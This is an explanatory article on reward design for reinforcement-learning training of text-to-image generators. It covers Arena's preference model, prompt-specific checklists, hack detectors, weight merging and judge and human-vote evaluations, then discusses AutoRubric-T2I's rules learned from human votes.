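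### Win rates against the untrained generator

Their main test uses 1,000 Arena user prompts that were not in the training set. For each prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash compares a picture from the trained generator with one from the untrained generator, then compares them again in the opposite order. The trained generator gets 1 point if Gemini picks its picture both times, half a point if the verdict changes with the order, and nothing if Gemini picks the other picture both times. The win rate is the average score. A win rate of 0.5 means training made no overall difference, and a lower one means it made the pictures worse by this measure.

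| Reward used to train FLUX.2-dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged mix of PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, GenEval and OCR | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| Faithfulness checklist alone | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Arena's preference model alone | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference model and faithfulness checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Stage 1: the same, plus a constraint checklist | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| Stage 2: the same, plus hack detectors | 0.635 | 0.567 |
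| Stage 3: Stages 1 and 2 merged | 0.660 | 0.572 |

The staged mix is the recipe released with DiffusionNFT, the reinforcement learning method used in all these runs. Three of its five stages use PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore (CLIP's similarity score), another adds GenEval, and another adds an OCR reward. The mix scored 0.290, well below the 0.461 from PickScore alone. A mixture of common rewards can therefore badly damage a strong generator, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding scores, because two stages also use different prompts.

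The 95% intervals extend about 0.025 either side of Gemini's figures, so those for the last three rows overlap. They reflect only variation from the choice of prompts. Each training recipe had one random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. Ban and colleagues also picked the best of five checkpoints from each run, using the same judge and 1,000 prompts. If the five were equally good and their errors independent, this choice alone would raise the win rate by about 0.015, which is enough to explain a result of 0.507 but not 0.642.

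GPT-5.4 also ranked the merged version first, but in its judgments the constraint checklist barely raised the score, from 0.557 to 0.561. One possible reason is that Gemini models not only judged the results but also wrote the checklists, filtered the training prompts and expanded the test prompts before generation, so training may have favoured Gemini's interpretation of prompts. On 791 public prompts from another source, Stage 1 scored 0.563, barely above the 0.556 for the version without the constraint checklist, while the merged version scored 0.601.

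### Five million votes

Arena's preference model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, with an added layer that produces one Bradley–Terry score. Ban and colleagues trained it on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. They removed careless voters and poor prompts. They also slightly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures and added faint noise, to make the score less sensitive to these changes.

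Training on this model alone kept the pictures' aesthetic quality at or above the untrained generator's level, but their faithfulness to the prompt fell below it and kept falling. The overall figure of 0.507 doesn't show this decline.

More votes made the preference model a better reward. Ban and colleagues repeated Stage 1 with checkpoints of the model that had processed fewer votes:

| Votes processed by the preference model | Win rate after Stage 1 |
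|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| All, about 5.6 million | 0.642 |

These checkpoints come from a single pass through the data with about 1,000 votes per update, so the first had received only about ten updates. It might have done much better with several passes over the same 10,000 votes. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes is also too small to distinguish from chance.

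Whether Arena's votes are more useful than older data depends on the judge. Replacing Arena's model with PickScore in the full recipe lowered the figure from 0.660 to 0.626 with Gemini as the judge, but raised it from 0.572 to 0.623 with GPT-5.4. PickScore did surprisingly well, given that it was trained on about a tenth as many votes and on much older pictures.

### A checklist for each prompt

The faithfulness reward uses the method from *Arena-T2I Hard*. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turns each of 10,000 prompts into about 18 yes/no questions. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers them for every picture, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

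Some questions depend on others. One prompt, which has 16 questions, asks for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. If the picture has no skulls, the program also answers "no" to whether the skulls are tiny and whether they form part of the mandala, so the picture loses 3 of 16 points. If there is no mandala, it loses 8. Without these dependencies, a picture could gain credit for details of an object that isn't there. When Ban, Xie and colleagues removed the dependencies, the resulting generator won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version.

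They also tested the accuracy of the answers and found that Qwen3.5-27B, a predecessor of the model used in the new recipe, agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. At that rate, a picture with 18 questions gets about one and a half wrong answers, so a one-question difference between two pictures may come only from wrong answers. The new paper acknowledges that no human annotators checked the questions themselves, so a question that misreads the prompt could go unnoticed.

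When the generator was trained on the checklist alone, its images lost detail and left out requested styles and scenery. As with HPS and the detector on Janus-Pro, the preference and faithfulness rewards worked better together. In an earlier run on FLUX.1-dev, the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. With PickScore added, faithfulness rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. The preference reward apparently helped the generator satisfy the checklist too, though the paper doesn't establish why.

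### Penalising additions only on strict prompts

A checklist of requested objects doesn't penalise extra ones. One test prompt describes children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on preferences and faithfulness drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Extra objects can make the requested idea easier to recognise, so the faithfulness reward may even encourage them.

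The constraint reward is a second checklist, covering whether the picture is free of unrequested objects and has the specified background and the right style. Many prompts leave room for invention, however, and someone who asks for an Impressionist country road probably won't object to flowers beside it. Gemini therefore labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, about 31% of the training set. For example, "Cat in red moccasins" is open, while a request for a pixel-art trading spaceship seen from above with no background is strict.

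Applying the constraint to every prompt lowered the win rate from 0.642 to 0.605 with Arena's preference model and from 0.581 to 0.520 with PickScore. In one example, the constraint replaced a harmless background with plain white. On the 791 outside prompts, the version that applied the constraint to every prompt scored 0.499, lower than the version with no constraint.

Two of the researchers checked the gate by labelling 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched Gemini's 89.5% of the time. Gemini missed 22 of the 122 prompts that they called strict and wrongly labelled 20 others as strict. These errors probably matter most for open prompts, where the constraint would penalise details that the user might have welcomed.

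### Turning several scores into one update

The preference score and the checklist scores have different scales, so the program standardises each one before adding them:

```
z = (score − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

R = z_preference + z_faithfulness + g · z_constraint
```

Here g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. A batch has 48 prompts with 24 pictures each. The standard deviation is calculated over the whole batch, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences between pictures for the same prompt the way standard GRPO does. The earlier recipe standardised scores within each prompt and won only 51.3% of comparisons against a plain weighted sum, so standardisation probably explains little of the overall improvement.

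To get a picture's advantage A, the program subtracts the prompt's average R and divides by the batch's standard deviation of R. DiffusionNFT then compares two directions for a noisy version of the picture: v_old, which the generator that made the picture would predict, and v, which leads to the finished picture. With the settings used here, the loss for one picture taken alone is smallest when the updated generator predicts:

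```
v_new = v_old + clip(A / 5, −1, 1) · (v − v_old)
```

An advantage of 1 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the picture, an advantage of −1 moves it the same distance away, and an advantage of 0 leaves it unchanged.

### Detectors that cancel a reward

Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures on which the best Stage 1 generator had failed, and found two recurring hacks. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also tended to produce photographic images when the prompt specified another style. For example, when asked for an illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's author, it produced an image that looked like a film still.

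Stage 2 adds a detector for each hack, one for garbled text and one for pictures that are too photographic. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions for both. Garbled text is visible in a single picture, so the text detector needs only a yes/no question. Excessive photographic style is harder to judge from one picture, so the style detector compares the picture with the untrained generator's picture for the same prompt. The style detector applies only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style.

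If an applicable detector finds its fault, it cancels any positive preference score:

```
z_preference  ←  min( z_preference, 0 )
```

Suppose four pictures for a storybook prompt have preference scores of 1.2, 0.8, −0.3 and −0.5, and are equal on everything else. The first looks like a photograph. Without the veto, it is 0.9 above the group's average, so training makes it more likely. The veto sets its score to 0, which is also the new average, so training pushes its likelihood neither up nor down. A picture without either fault gets no bonus for avoiding them.

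The alternative, adding a fourth reward for passing the detectors, scored 0.526, against 0.635 for the veto. With PickScore, the gap was wider (0.419 against 0.571). Ban and colleagues argue that an added reward gives the generator something new to exploit. It could earn the reward by drawing less text or making its illustrations flatter, even where this makes the picture worse.

Standardisation may have made the added reward especially harmful. If 95% of pictures in a batch passed a detector and the program standardised that result like the other scores, a pass would score 0.23 and a failure −4.4. One failure would outweigh almost any difference in preference or faithfulness. A smaller weight might have narrowed the gap, but the paper tested only a weight of 1.

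The veto formula compares a picture's preference score with the batch average, which includes other prompts, although Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. If every picture for a prompt scores below the batch average, the veto does nothing, and the best of them is still reinforced even if it has garbled text. If they all score well above the average, a vetoed picture drops far below the rest. Using each prompt's own average instead would avoid this.

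Vetoing was clearly better than adding a reward, but the evidence that the detectors improved the generator is weaker. Stage 2's win rate was slightly below Stage 1's, although clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% in Stage 1. Counting garbled words and unwanted photographs before and after would test the detectors more directly. The detectors also cover only hacks that people have already found. The best two checkpoints in the Stage 2 run were 60 and 90 out of 150, so longer training still made the results worse.

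### Merging two generators

Stages 1 and 2 often failed on different prompts. Stage 1 clearly lost to the untrained generator on 204 prompts and Stage 2 on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the two runs' changes to the generator's weights, which requires no further training and produces a single generator.

The merged version reached 0.660, compared with 0.644 for an average of two checkpoints from the same run. That difference is small, but merging the two stages also helped with PickScore (from 0.581 for Stage 1 to 0.626) and on the outside prompts (from 0.563 to 0.601), which makes chance a less likely explanation. Even a run with PickScore and only 1,000 training prompts reached 0.615 after merging. Ban and colleagues plan to release those prompts, so other groups should be able to check this version without Arena's votes.

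### Ideogram 4

Ideogram 4 is particularly good at rendering text, and training damaged this ability. Ban and colleagues therefore added an OCR reward to all their Ideogram runs. A vision-language model transcribes the text in each picture without access to the prompt, and each requested phrase earns:

```
0.5 · exact match + 0.3 · similarity + 0.2 · share of words found
```

If a sign should read "OPEN DAILY" but reads "OPEN DALY", the exact match is 0, half the words are right, and the similarity is 0.9. The reward is 0.37, compared with 0.9 under Flow-GRPO's edit-distance formula, because half of it depends on getting the whole phrase right. This score applies only to prompts that request text.

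Even with the OCR reward, training on Arena's preference model alone gave a win rate of 0.266, far lower than on FLUX.2-dev. Adding the faithfulness checklist raised it to 0.401, and adding the gated constraint raised it to 0.553. The preference model may have been trained on few pictures this good. Arena's (2026) leaderboard from 5 June, two days before the training votes end, shows only 3,479 votes for an open Ideogram model with the same score as Ideogram 4.

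The two judges' results differ more here. Without the constraint, the win rate is 0.401 with Gemini as judge and 0.579 with GPT-5.4, so the results conflict on whether training helped. For Stage 1, the win rate with GPT-5.4 is 0.623. Ban and colleagues found no clear hacks in the Stage 1 pictures, so they stopped there.

### Votes from people

They then put the trained generators on Arena's website, where people voted without knowing which generator had made each picture. Arena converts votes to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote.

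| Generator | Untrained | Trained | Expected win rate from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 53% |

This is the best evidence that the recipe works, because no model judges the pictures. If the errors are independent, the gain is about 69 ± 19 points for FLUX.2-dev and 20 ± 14 for Ideogram 4. The FLUX.2-dev gain is solid, but the Ideogram 4 gain could be very small. FLUX.2-dev scored 1190 after stage 1, so the later stages added about 12 points, which is less than the margin of error.

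The votes also provide a rough check on the two model judges. For the merged FLUX.2-dev, the expected win rate of 60% lies between Gemini's 66% and GPT-5.4's 57%. For Ideogram 4, the expected 53% is closer to Gemini's 55% than to GPT-5.4's 62%. The check is rough because the Elo ratings come from matches against many generators rather than direct matches between the trained and untrained versions.

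Arena has an interest in the result, since it runs the leaderboard and developed the recipe. The training prompts, the preference votes and the final votes also come from users of the same website. On 5 June the leaderboard had 5.4 million votes, so the preference model probably learned from most of them. The final votes are a fair test of whether training pleased Arena's users, but a weaker test of whether it would please people elsewhere.

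The trained Ideogram 4 had the highest score of any open model in the paper's comparison with the leaderboard of 4 September. It still scored below the best proprietary generators. The paper lists one at 1261, and an OpenAI model led the June leaderboard with 1385. A generator rated 1224 should win about 28% of votes against one rated 1385.

### Rules learned from preferences

Arena's checklists say what a picture must contain, but people's votes don't determine which questions they include or how much each one counts. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, released in May, derived written rules from the votes themselves. (*Explicit reward criteria for visual generation*, another project from that month, also gives a vision-language model written criteria.) Their procedure needs only 256 pairs of pictures with human choices:

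1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one picture in each pair, and turns its explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B checks every picture against every rule, and the program records the probability p of "yes".
3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices. A penalty on the size of the weights removes redundant rules, and the program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights.
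4. Gemini examines pairs that the rules still get wrong and proposes new rules. The process repeats for ten rounds.

The reward is the weighted sum of the probabilities:

```
r = w_1 · p_1 + w_2 · p_2 + … + w_N · p_N
```

The regression uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as ImageReward, but the score must be a sum of answers to written questions, so people can see which answers raise it. The table shows how this places rubrics between the two older kinds of reward.

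| Reward | Criteria | Weights | What examines the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | not written down | learned from votes | a network trained on votes |
| AutoRubric-T2I | rules derived from votes | learned from votes | a general vision-language model |
| Arena's checklists | questions derived from the prompt | equal | a general vision-language model |
| GenEval | fixed rules | pass or fail | an object detector and CLIP |

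AutoRubric-T2I is closer to a preference model, while Arena's checklists are closer to GenEval. Both can check more than an object detector can, but they inherit the vision-language model's errors.

On MMRB2, a set of human choices between pictures from recent generators, Qwen3-VL-8B with the learned rules was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. Without the rules, Qwen scored 26.5% when it rated pictures separately, mostly because it gave many pairs equal scores. Counting ties as half right raises that to 58.0%, so the rules added about 4.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.4% with the rules and 70.8% when it compared the two pictures directly, so the choice of judge matters more than the rules. HPSv3 did better on its own test set, scoring 74.0% against 63.9% for Qwen with the rules.

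The rules also worked as a training reward. Before this training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 65.3 on the short prompts of TIIF, a benchmark of instruction following. It scored 68.8 after training with HPSv3 as the reward, and 71.6 after training with rules learned from HPSv3's data. Thirty graduate students chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and picked the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Twenty prompts is a small sample, even with many judges. The reward also takes a lot of compute, because the vision-language model has to answer about 20 questions separately for every picture.

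Readable rules aren't necessarily good ones. In the set that Qwen3-VL-8B learned from HPSv3's data, realistic and sophisticated lighting has the heaviest weight (1.52). Another rule, weighted 0.76, puts atmosphere and composition above correct text and object counts when the picture is much more attractive. The rule that a picture must include all the main subjects has a weight of only 0.10, although other rules partly cover this. Kao and colleagues have in effect written down a bias that would be hidden in a preference model's parameters. A developer who disagreed with it could delete the rule and refit the remaining weights in a few seconds.
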